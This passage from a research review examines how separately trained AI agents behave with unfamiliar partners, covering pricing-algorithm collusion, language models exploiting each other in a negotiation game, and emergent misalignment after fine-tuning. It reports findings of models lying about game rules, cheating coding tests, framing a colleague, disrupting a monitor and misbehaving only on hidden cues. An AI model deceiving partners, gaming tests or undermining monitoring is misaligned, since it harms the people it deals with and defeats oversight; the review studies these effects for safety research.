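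These tests revealed weaknesses that didn't show in training scores. In two coordination games, some agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did about as well in training as agents trained to maximise their own. With unfamiliar agents, they scored closer to an agent acting at random. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But Leibo and colleagues trained each type of agent only once per game, so the results don't show how much this weakness varies between runs.

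A 2023 contest used four of the games. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which had 51 tests that the teams could not train on. Eight teams beat the best existing baseline. The winning entry used hand-written rules, including some for telling focal players from background ones.

Many high-scoring entries were bad for the background agents. In one recorded match, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then shared its territory peacefully. The organisers had wanted agents that pursued their goals in ways that also benefited the group, but the ranking counted only the focal agents' rewards, so behaviour that was misaligned with the contest's purpose helped entrants win.

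The problem was not necessarily emergent, because it was especially severe among entries with handwritten rules, whose programmers may have intended it. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that future contests should measure social welfare in several ways, and suggest also studying the background agents' rewards.

### Incompatibility, incompetence or hostility

An agent that fails to cooperate with a stranger may have an incompatible convention, lack the necessary skill or be hostile. Researchers can usually tell these causes apart with a few control matches. The table shows the expected results, assuming that only one cause is present and that any hostility is directed only at strangers.

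| Control match | Incompatible convention | Incompetence | Hostility to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with its own training partners | Both do well | Both do badly | Both do well |
| Agent with partners from many other runs | Good results with some, poor with others | Poor results with most | Partners do badly, often to the agent's benefit |
| Agent with a training partner that looks like a stranger | Both do well | Both do badly | Agent harms its partner |

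Researchers should test agents in self-play first, because it can reveal incompetence at the task without involving unfamiliar partners. In the predator task of Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, teams trained with a method called IQL averaged 2.0 points in self-play, compared with 4.4 when mixed with VDN teams. They did badly with unfamiliar partners mainly because they were poor at the task. Similarly, none of the agents that Leibo and colleagues trained for Melting Pot's cooking games scored above random even in self-play, so their failures with unfamiliar partners provide no evidence about conventions.

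An agent can score well in self-play without being generally competent, as experiments with the game Overcooked show. To find out why an agent fails with a partner from a separate training run, researchers can let that partner play the first part of a match and then replace it with the agent's usual partner. If the agent still fails, it probably can't handle the situation the unfamiliar partner left behind. If it recovers, the unfamiliar partner's continuing behaviour was the more likely problem.

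Matching an agent with partners from many other runs helps identify its conventions. An agent that works well with one group of runs and badly with another probably has a convention that only the first group shares. An agent that succeeds only with its own partners may have a rare convention, like the Hanabi agent that averaged half a point with everyone else. Two adaptable agents may fail because each waits for the other, so adaptable agents also need to be tested with a partner that follows a fixed convention.

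Researchers need separate scores for each player to detect hostility. A clash of conventions usually hurts both players, as when two robots collide, while a hostile agent may gain from its partner's loss. In both Hanabi and the stranger test by Hawili and colleagues, the whole team shares one score, so sabotage and misunderstanding would look the same in the results.

The disguise match is useful when agents can recognise one another. In the territory game, researchers could give a focal agent the appearance of a background agent without changing how it plays. If its former allies attacked it, unfamiliar behaviour or a lack of skill would not explain the attack well. An agent may also attack a stranger only because it never saw that appearance in training, so researchers should run the reverse match too, with a real stranger disguised as an ally. If the attacks stop, the agent was reacting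 to how the stranger looked, and if they continue, it was reacting to how the stranger played.

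## Collusion and exploitation among separately trained agents

Pricing algorithms are the clearest case in which researchers found a harmful pattern of behaviour between agents trained together and then tested it with new partners. Simulated sellers that learn by trial and error often settle on prices well above the competitive level without being told to collude. Their designers asked for profit, so the problem is harm to customers rather than disobedience.

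### The pricing game

The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues introduced the standard version of the experiment in 2020. Two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time, round after round. Each unit costs 1 to make. If firm *i* charges *pᵢ* and its rival charges *pⱼ*, firm *i* sells

*qᵢ* = e^((2 − *pᵢ*)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *pᵢ*)/0.25) + e^((2 − *pⱼ*)/0.25) + 1)

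and earns (*pᵢ* − 1)*qᵢ*. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm.

If both firms charge about 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone. This is the competitive outcome, or Nash equilibrium, and each firm earns 0.223 per round. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.92, as a single owner of both firms would, and each earns 0.338. This is hard to sustain, because a firm that cuts its price to 1.65 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns 0.41 and leaves the rival with 0.19.

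The collusion index measures where the average profit π lies between these two outcomes:

(π − π(competitive)) / (π(monopoly) − π(competitive)).

The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. If both firms charge 1.70, each earns 0.304, and the index is (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.338 − 0.223), or about 0.7. Some papers calculate the index from prices instead, which would give 0.5 here, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable. A positive index also doesn't prove collusion. Sellers that choose prices at random score 0.38 in the version of the game used in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026).

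### How the sellers learn

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table of estimates. The table has a row for every pair of prices the firms could have charged in the last round and a column for every price the agent could charge next. With 20 possible prices, that makes 400 rows and 20 columns. Each entry estimates the agent's total future profit from charging that price, with later rounds counting for less. After each round, the program updates the entry the agent has just used:

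new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the next row).

Here α is the learning rate, typically 0.15, and δ is the discount factor on future profit, typically 0.95. With these values, if the old entry is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the highest entry in the next row is 5.40, the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.40) ≈ 5.06.

The agents begin by choosing prices at random. Random choices become rarer as training continues, and eventually each agent always charges the price with the highest entry in the current row.

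### What happened with new partners

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained 250 pairs of agents at each of eight cost levels, for over 2 million rounds on average. The average index between training partners ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 across cost levels. At the lowest costs, nearly every available price was above the competitive one, so high profits there are not very surprising. At the higher costs, random pricing earned less than competitive pricing, yet the agents reached 0.70 or more.

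The researchers then froze the agents and matched each with an agent from another run. In the simplest test, the two runs differed only in their random seeds. The index fell to an average of about 0 over the first 1,000 rounds, and it stayed there when the agents played on until their prices settled.

When the new partner also had different costs, the index fell by 72% on average. This drop was smaller mainly because the firm with lower costs made large profits, so it isn't evidence that these pairs cooperated better.

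Finally, Eschenbaum and colleagues let the agents keep updating their tables after the rematch, without random exploration. Profits dropped at first but stayed above the competitive level, and the index eventually returned to a fairly high value. The recovery took so many rounds that the researchers considered it impractical in a real market.

A later experiment confirms the initial breakdown of collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents, froze them and tested 2,000 random rematches. Their price-based collusion index fell from 0.669 in the original pairs to 0.134 in the rematches.

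### Same prices, different strategies

Two runs can settle on the same high price and still be incompatible, because their agents may respond differently when something disturbs that price. Suppose there are only three prices, and agents from two runs have learned these rules:

| Prices in the last round | Agents from run A charge | Agents from run B charge |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
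| Both medium | Low | High |
| Both low | High | Medium |
| Any other combination | Low | Medium |

If one agent in run A cuts its price, both charge the low price for a round and then return to the high price. The agents in run B do the same, except that they return to the medium price. The two pairs look equally collusive, and both appear to punish a price cut and then forgive it.

When an agent from run A is paired with one from run B, any disturbance leaves them stuck. A charges the low price until B matches it, while B charges the medium price until A matches it, so neither ever changes its price. They keep the high price only if both start with it, which is one of nine possible starting positions.

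Eschenbaum and colleagues compared two training runs that differed only in their seeds. Both had settled on the same high price, but their prices followed different paths after a forced cut. In two other runs with matching prices, one pair of agents returned to the high price from every possible starting position, while the other pair could end up elsewhere.

Such differences are likely because, once the agents have settled on a price, they keep using the same row of their tables. The other rows mostly contain estimates from early training, when both agents were still experimenting, and those estimates depend on chance events in each run. Researchers who record only the final price therefore miss nearly all of what distinguishes one run from another. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that even agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price scored only 0.138 after a rematch.

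Starting positions also affect how much collusion appears. Eschenbaum and colleagues chose them at random, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso averaged over all 225 positions. Both teams would probably have found more collusion if they had started every rematch at the agents' usual high prices.

### Do the agents really punish price cuts?

Economists usually explain stable high prices by the threat of retaliation. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent to cut its price for a round, its training partner cut its own price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and prices usually recovered within a few rounds. In 92% of pairs, the forced cut cost the deviating agent more than it gained.

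But in 960 pairs, the partner also cut its price when the researchers forced a price increase, which is odd for a strategy meant to discourage undercutting. In 914 pairs, every starting position led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

The researchers also calculated the most profitable response to each frozen agent, which would earn a seller 17.5% more on average than the agent's training partner earned. The apparent punishment makes a single clumsy price cut unprofitable, but a well-planned series of cuts would still be profitable. The high prices last because neither agent tries such a series.

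This conclusion may not extend to better learning algorithms. In some runs, the more advanced algorithms studied in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) learned collusive prices that were best responses to each other, and did so much faster.

### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that one change, letting agents see only their own last price, kept prices high when the agents were paired with new partners. At the higher cost levels, agents trained this way learned high prices and charged them just as consistently with new partners as with those they had trained with.

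The stability follows almost directly from the design. If a frozen agent's next price depends only on its own last price, its partner cannot affect that price. The agent could still have behaved differently from a new starting price, but random starts generally led to the same outcome.

Such an agent also can't retaliate. In the standard game, a rival that learned to charge 1.65 against a fixed price of 1.92 would earn 0.41 per round. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let these agents keep learning, their profits were lower than with frozen tables, as one would expect if they began to undercut each other. The high prices therefore persist with new partners of the same kind, but probably wouldn't with a partner that looks for the best response.

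Arslan and colleagues provide more evidence that high prices don't require punishment. In a pre-registered experiment, they randomly assigned agents either to keep one training partner or to change partners regularly. Keeping one partner raised the profit index by 0.27 on average (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35). When agents couldn't see their rival's prices, and so couldn't punish a price cut, those that kept one partner still reached an index of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for those that changed partners.

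A possible explanation is that two agents learn from the same events when they meet repeatedly. When one tries a high price, the other earns more at the same moment, whatever it is charging. Both agents' estimates can then rise together without either reacting to the other. Only about half of the predictions the researchers made in advance from this theory came true.

Their experiment also provides a control for rematching tests. When plain Q-learning agents were matched with agents they had not trained with, those trained with one partner lost 0.28 on the index and those trained with several lost 0.18. The difference of 0.10 has an interval that includes zero. Much of the drop after a rematch may therefore come from meeting any unfamiliar agent, rather than from having adapted to one particular partner.

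### Collusion that returns

Rematching frozen agents shows what they carry over from training, but real sellers can keep adapting. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) asked whether firms that choose their agents rationally would still collude.

They ran 500 training games and sorted the resulting 1,000 agents by two measures. Paired cooperativeness is an agent's expected discounted profit with its training partner, averaged over all starting positions. Cooperative robustness is based on the same average when the opponent plays the best response to the agent. From these measures, the researchers defined three groups:

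- "Less colluding" agents were in the bottom third for cooperativeness and the middle third for robustness.
- "Colluding" agents were in the top third for cooperativeness but the bottom third for robustness, so a clever opponent could exploit them.
- "Robust colluding" agents were in the top third for both.

Each firm then chooses one of ten options before the pricing begins. Nine combine a group with a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005, and the tenth is an untrained agent with a random table and a rate of 0.5. The researchers call this choice the meta-game. To calculate its payoffs, they drew one agent for each option, let every combination play from a random starting position, and recorded the profits. They repeated this for 40 draws, with 100 starting positions per draw, and never matched an agent with itself or its training partner.

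A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by changing its own choice. When each firm had a cost of 1 and play lasted 10,000 rounds, there was one equilibrium in which both firms chose colluding agents with the fastest learning rate, and the index reached about 0.7. In another, the firms chose at random between these agents and robust ones, and the index was about 0.5.

The first equilibrium depends on small differences in payoff. A fast-learning colluding agent earns 0.28 per round against another, and four of the other nine options earn the same against it, to two decimal places. When Luo and colleagues tested a finer set of learning rates, the equilibrium shifted to robust agents with an index of about 0.4. Some collusion therefore seems fairly stable in this setting, but the agents a rational firm would choose seem to change with the options available.

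Collusion weakened under several conditions:

- **Less time.** With 3,000 rounds, firms mostly chose robust agents with the slowest learning rate. These earned 0.24 against each other, an index of between 0.1 and 0.2.
- **Unequal costs.** If one firm's costs were 0.8 and the other's were 1, the cheaper firm did better by competing, and collusion did not last.
- **Lower costs for both.** When both firms had costs of 0.8, undercutting became more tempting and the index fell.
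- **Pessimistic starting estimates.** In the main tests, the researchers rescaled each agent's table so that its highest estimates matched monopoly profits. Lower starting estimates led to less collusion.

Some arithmetic helps explain the effect of the starting estimates. With a discount of 0.95, a steady profit of 0.34 is worth 0.34 / 0.05 = 6.8, and a steady profit of 0.22 is worth 4.4. If an agent's highest estimate starts at 6.8 but the agent earns only 0.22, the update moves that estimate towards 0.22 + 0.95 × 6.8 = 6.68. The estimate falls, and the agent eventually tries another price. If the highest estimate starts at 4.4, the update moves it towards 0.22 + 0.95 × 4.4 = 4.4, so it stays the same and gives the agent no reason to stop pricing competitively.

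Eschenbaum and colleagues were right that collusion disappears when frozen agents meet strangers, but given these results, it may recover soon enough to matter. If sellers change prices every 15 minutes, 10,000 rounds take about three months. At that pace, the 2 million rounds of the original training would take 57 years.

The recovery doesn't necessarily come from the agents' training. Untrained agents with random tables and optimistic estimates reached an index of about 0.65 with each other, so fast learning from optimistic estimates can evidently produce collusion by itself. Training adds protection against exploitation, since most trained agents could exploit the untrained ones.

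### Who chooses the learning settings

The result also depends on what firms can choose. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) studied a different meta-game, in which each designer chooses a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount. They gave each designer 1,000 possible settings and simulated all one million combinations 40 times each. The only equilibrium produced noisy prices slightly above the competitive level. They concluded that strong collusion requires designers to coordinate their settings.

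The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Carissimo and colleagues counted the profits lost while agents were still learning, whereas Luo and colleagues did not count losses from the initial training. Luo and colleagues' agents had also trained with partners that used the same settings.

Other evidence suggests that differences between agents make collusion harder. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found that agents with different learning settings rarely all earned more than the competitive profit, although agents that also modelled their rivals could do so. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of language models began colluding after 195 rounds on average, but no sustained collusion emerged when a language model faced a trained Q-learning agent.

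A tournament among agents trained with the same recipe could overstate the risk of collusion in a market with many kinds of agents. If the agents stop learning before they play, the tournament could also understate the risk from agents that keep learning. Researchers can test for this understatement by playing each pairing twice, once with frozen agents and once with copies that keep learning.

### Exploitation that self-play hides

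In the pricing game, a harmful pattern disappeared when agents met new partners, but new partners can also reveal harm that never appears in self-play. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* includes a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split, in which two language models divide ten coins. Each model receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the model with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The models exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

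The best joint strategy is for both models to reveal their hands honestly and give all the coins to the model that values them more. This earns 100 points per round, or 50 per model on average. If both models always ask for everything, each gets five coins and averages (50 + 5) / 2 = 27.5 points.

The researchers first used ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded each model only for its own points. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy. In self-play, they honestly reported their hands to each other, and then each requested all ten coins. Their average score of 27.5 was low, but neither model was exploiting the other.

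The exploitation appeared when the researchers matched these greedy models with cooperative ones, which they had trained by rewarding the pair's total score. The cooperative models averaged 49.9 points in self-play but 17.5 against the greedy models, which averaged 50.6 in those matches. Self-play had not revealed that the greedy models could exploit the cooperative ones.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to use little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the learner began to exploit its opponent. It sometimes lied about the rules, claiming, for example, that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. Averaged over three training runs, the learner's score rose and its opponent's fell. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

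These lies arose from training against a particular victim, so an ordinary tournament of frozen entrants might not have revealed the weakness. To find out how badly an entrant can be exploited, researchers need to train or calculate an opponent to exploit it, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for their pricing agents.

### Training agents to reciprocate

The researchers then tried a training method called Advantage Alignment, which encourages an agent to help partners that have treated it well. It uses the "advantage" of an action, meaning how much more an agent earns after that action than it earns on average in comparable games. Let *Aₜ* be the agent's own advantage in round *t* and *Bₜ* its partner's. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens an action in proportion to *Aₜ*. Advantage Alignment uses

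*Aₜ* + βγ*Bₜ* Σ γ^(*t* − *k*)*Aₖ*,

where the sum covers all earlier rounds *k*, γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has recently done well, the sum is positive, and training also strengthens actions that benefit the partner. If it has done badly, the sum is negative, and training discourages such actions.

In Trust-and-Split, agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 points in self-play. Against greedy agents, they averaged 26.2 points while their opponents averaged 30.0, and they lost far less than the unconditional cooperators did. New agents trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate.

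However, Advantage Alignment agents weren't entirely fair. They averaged 44.9 points against unconditional cooperators, who averaged 37.1. Self-play could not have revealed this imbalance either.

The researchers also trained eight seeds of each method but only paired agents with the same seed number, so an Advantage Alignment agent from seed 1 never played one from seed 2. This omission matters because agents from different seeds could have learned incompatible ways of signalling cooperation or forgiving a greedy offer, as the pricing agents did.

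### When a failed run is not a different strategy

The average of 41.6 points includes the two poor seeds, which ended near the greedy score of 27.5, so the other six must have averaged about 46.

Reinforcement learning calculates its updates from the probability that a model assigns to each piece of text it generates. The numerical mismatch linked to these failures arose when the probabilities during generation stopped matching those that the training software calculated for the same text. The resulting updates were faulty, and the models' language began to deteriorate. The models often broke the required answer format and had to try again, which slowed the runs and left time for fewer updates.

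A low score can therefore mean that an agent has learned to be greedy or that it can no longer play properly. Researchers can tell these apart by matching the agent with unconditional cooperators and counting its malformed answers. A greedy agent should earn much more than its partner, while a damaged one probably won't.

A change in conduct can be real even if its cause is numerical. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, rounding differences alone changed how often working models admitted their failures. For the two failed seeds here, researchers could return to a version saved before the probabilities diverged, correct the mismatch and repeat the rest of the training several times. If the agents then usually learned to cooperate, the mismatch would be the likely cause of the low scores, but if they still became greedy, the training recipe would be the more likely cause.

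## Misaligned behaviour across repeated fine-tuning

The most direct evidence on how often a training recipe produces a misaligned model comes from experiments without tournament matches. Researchers fine-tune a language model, ask it questions and have another model grade the answers. Some repeat the training with new random seeds.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault can make it behave harmfully on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to eight questions unrelated to coding about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o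 gave no misaligned answers, while a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

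The 20% is a share of answers, not of training runs. It would be the same whether every run produced a model that gave bad answers a fifth of the time or one run in five produced a model that always did. The figure also depends on the questions. The researchers had picked these eight questions for their interesting results, and on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance, only 6% of answers were bad.

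### Twelve open models, two seeds

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how widely the effect occurs by fine-tuning 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Any fine-tuning can slightly erode a model's good behaviour, so they also trained a second copy of each model on secure code and measured the difference between the two. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "To avoid being shut down, I'm willing to", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned.

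They ran the training with two seeds, 100 and 200. Only two models were significantly worse than their secure-code twins with both seeds, and three more were significantly worse with only one. The table shows how many points worse they were, and an asterisk marks a significant difference. The last column shows how much of the insecure-coding task each misaligned run had learned by its last checkpoint without significant misalignment.

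| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Task learned before misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* | 93.3% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | 96.6% and 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* | 100% |

A significant result with one seed and not the other doesn't prove that the two runs differ. The scores of the two DeepSeek-V3.1-Base runs are 0.95 points apart. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9 points for the runs, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 for the gap. Since the gap is smaller than its standard error, both runs may be equally misaligned.

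A clean result from two seeds is also weak evidence that a model is unaffected. If neither run becomes misaligned, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would is still 78%. If both become misaligned, the 95% lower bound is 22%.

The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment across 13 models, including GPT-4o. But a few models above 200 billion parameters account for most of the correlation, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that differences between model families, rather than size, could explain it.

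### Does overtraining explain it?

In five of the seven misaligned runs, the last safe checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after a model has learned its task, and that stopping early usually avoids it.

The definition of "safe" is lenient, because a checkpoint counted as safe if it was not significantly worse than its secure-code twin. With a standard error of 0.9 points, a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base could be 1.7 points worse and still pass, although the fully trained model was only 2.3 points worse. The right moment to stop training also varied between runs. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

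On prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code counterpart, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model. Stopping Qwen3-235B early may therefore have hidden some of its misalignment from the standard test.

Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about early stopping. They followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through training with five seeds. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their coding before step 40 and in their misalignment only after it. Their coding performance kept improving after that step, so stopping there would have left some of the skill unlearned. In both studies the skill appears before the misalignment, but the studies differ in how much of the skill is left to learn when misalignment begins.

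A third study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), found that misalignment generally rose as the model learned its training data better, measured by falling training loss. None of the several learning-rate schedules tested produced clearly less misalignment at the same training loss. This is compatible with misalignment appearing late in training, since loss can keep falling after the model's insecure coding has stopped changing. It fits less well with the idea that the extra training is an avoidable mistake.

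Overtraining is a poor explanation for the misalignment seen with medical data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. Stopping early enough to avoid misalignment would have left every model with less than 90% of the task learned. Some of the test sentences are about human safety, so part of this result may be the trained behaviour itself. *Emergent Misalignment*, which examines a smaller Qwen model at every checkpoint, also reports an early change on medical data, with a spike in hallucination before other misaligned behaviour.

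Some large models trained on insecure code may therefore be overtrained, but overtraining does not account for emergent misalignment in general. The late onset of misalignment is another reason for a tournament to give every entrant the same amount of training and to keep the earlier checkpoints.

### How the data changes the result

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, varied the share of faulty examples in a fine-tuning dataset fixed at 6,000 examples. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25% of the health advice it was trained on was subtly wrong, whereas 75% of the examples had to be faulty when it was trained on code.

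The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. One feature was most active on text by morally dubious characters, and artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. The feature's activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was faulty, although the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

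That early signal may reflect misalignment that the questions did not reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25.0% when the model was asked to answer inside a Python template like those in the training data. With 20% insecure code, the rate with the template was still 22.3%, and some misalignment remained with 5%. The figures of 25% and 75% from Wang and colleagues are therefore thresholds for visible misalignment on one set of questions, and may not be safe levels of faulty data.

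Misalignment depends on the format of the training data as well as its content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Such format changes cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets they tested.

The length of training answers can mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had also reported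 rapid realignment, with about 120 examples of secure code, and that result is worth checking for the same problem.

These results affect how researchers should choose a tournament's data subsets. Suppose 15% of a large pool of examples is faulty. Nearly all random subsets of 6,000 examples would be between 14% and 16% faulty, so researchers could learn almost nothing about the effect of faulty data by comparing them. Subsets divided by source or topic could range from fault-free to entirely faulty. They would probably also differ in format and length, so researchers would need to match them on both before attributing differences in behaviour to the faulty data.

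### Reward hacking across runs

The models above learned from faulty examples, but tournament agents more often learn by reinforcement. The usual danger there is reward hacking, or earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tests also became misaligned elsewhere. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this result at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models.

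The models received programming problems with tests they could cheat in three ways, such as by ending the program with a success code. In one version of the experiment, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the loopholes. They then went through reinforcement learning, with no hints in the prompts and two seeds per model. Both Olmo models learned to cheat with both seeds, while both GPT-OSS models failed to learn to cheat. The Olmo models then took six tests of misalignment, including one of whether a model would frame a colleague and one of whether it would disrupt a monitoring system.

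| Model and seed | Framed a colleague | Disrupted the monitor | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The two seeds have similar averages, but they differ by 26 percentage points in how often Olmo 7B framed a colleague. The percentages for this test are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 answers per model. If so, chance variation in the answers would rarely produce such a large gap. It could easily explain the smaller differences on the monitoring test.

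The gap also reversed in another version of the experiment, whose prompts also described the loopholes. In that version, the first seed of Olmo 7B framed a colleague in 44% of cases and the second in 71%. This fits the earlier point that a seed has no fixed tendencies.

Golechha and colleagues report consistent reward hacking but inconsistent misalignment. We would expect this if behaviour varies most where training specifies it least, because the reward directly encouraged cheating but left the model's wider conduct open. Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned when they trained a comparison model with the loopholes closed, so cheating may not explain all of its misalignment.

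Competition for approval may have similar side effects. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes Qwen and Llama models trained to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. Misalignment increased in nine of ten comparisons. The comparisons involve only two model families, so they are weaker evidence than ten unrelated experiments.

### 104 fine-tunes, one seed each

Researchers with a fixed budget can repeat a few recipes many times or try many recipes once. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) took the second approach. Their benchmark, EMERGE, covers eight open models and 13 datasets, and they trained each of the 104 combinations once.

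The test used 3,202 items to measure eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. It excluded items on the same subject as the training data. A score of 0 means that fine-tuning changed nothing, and 1 is the worst possible result. The models' average scores over the 13 datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score.

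Testing multiple datasets and behaviours showed that models with the same misalignment rate can still behave differently. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions, averaged over the eight models, but increased discrimination by 0.18.

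The benchmark also showed no clear link between misalignment and model size. This doesn't necessarily contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion parameters and their correlation depended on models with more than 200 billion.

The benchmark used only one seed per combination, so it can't show whether retraining would give the same result. Its error bars are narrow, such as 0.213 to 0.225 for Gemma-3-12B, because they reflect only the choice of test items. If retraining changed each combination's score with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over 13 datasets would reduce this to about 0.03, still enough to reorder the four models that score between 0.197 and 0.236. Ministral's lead of 0.26 over the next model would almost certainly remain.

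Domingues and colleagues paired most models with a twin fine-tuned on harmless data with the same seed. The same seed has different effects on different data, so training randomness could still cause differences between the two, although they argue that it can't. The harmless twins scored near zero across the whole benchmark, which shows that harmless fine-tuning rarely causes misalignment.

### How many entrants a tournament needs

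The studies above trained between one and eight models per recipe. That is enough to show that misalignment can occur, and sometimes that it varies, but not to estimate how often it occurs. If about 20% of runs produce a misaligned agent, researchers need about 62 independent runs to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a recipe with a 10% rate and one with a 30% rate, they need about 62 runs of each, or about 124 in total.

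Researchers also need to judge each run on enough questions or situations, or the runs will look more different than they are. Zhang and colleagues compared models they had trained with different learning schedules. The largest advantage in alignment that any run had over one with a higher training loss was 14 to 16 points out of 100 on 24 questions about harmful behaviour, but only about 2 points on the full set of 320. The models had answered every question 100 times, so the larger gap came from having too few questions rather than too few answers. In a tournament, this would favour testing agents in many different situations over repeating the same match many times.

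### Why a misaligned entrant can look ordinary

Match prompts may lack the cues that trigger an agent's misaligned behaviour. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Further training on harmless conversations did not reliably remove such triggers. Some models trained on insecure code still misbehaved in coding contexts after 10,000 harmless examples.

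Li and colleagues, who had changed the format of training data, also found a way to estimate this risk before fine-tuning. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the training data in the original model's internal activity. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. They grouped prompts before calculating this and reported the result from each network's best layer, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Still, researchers could use the method to check whether a tournament's prompts are likely to bring out harmful behaviour learned in training.

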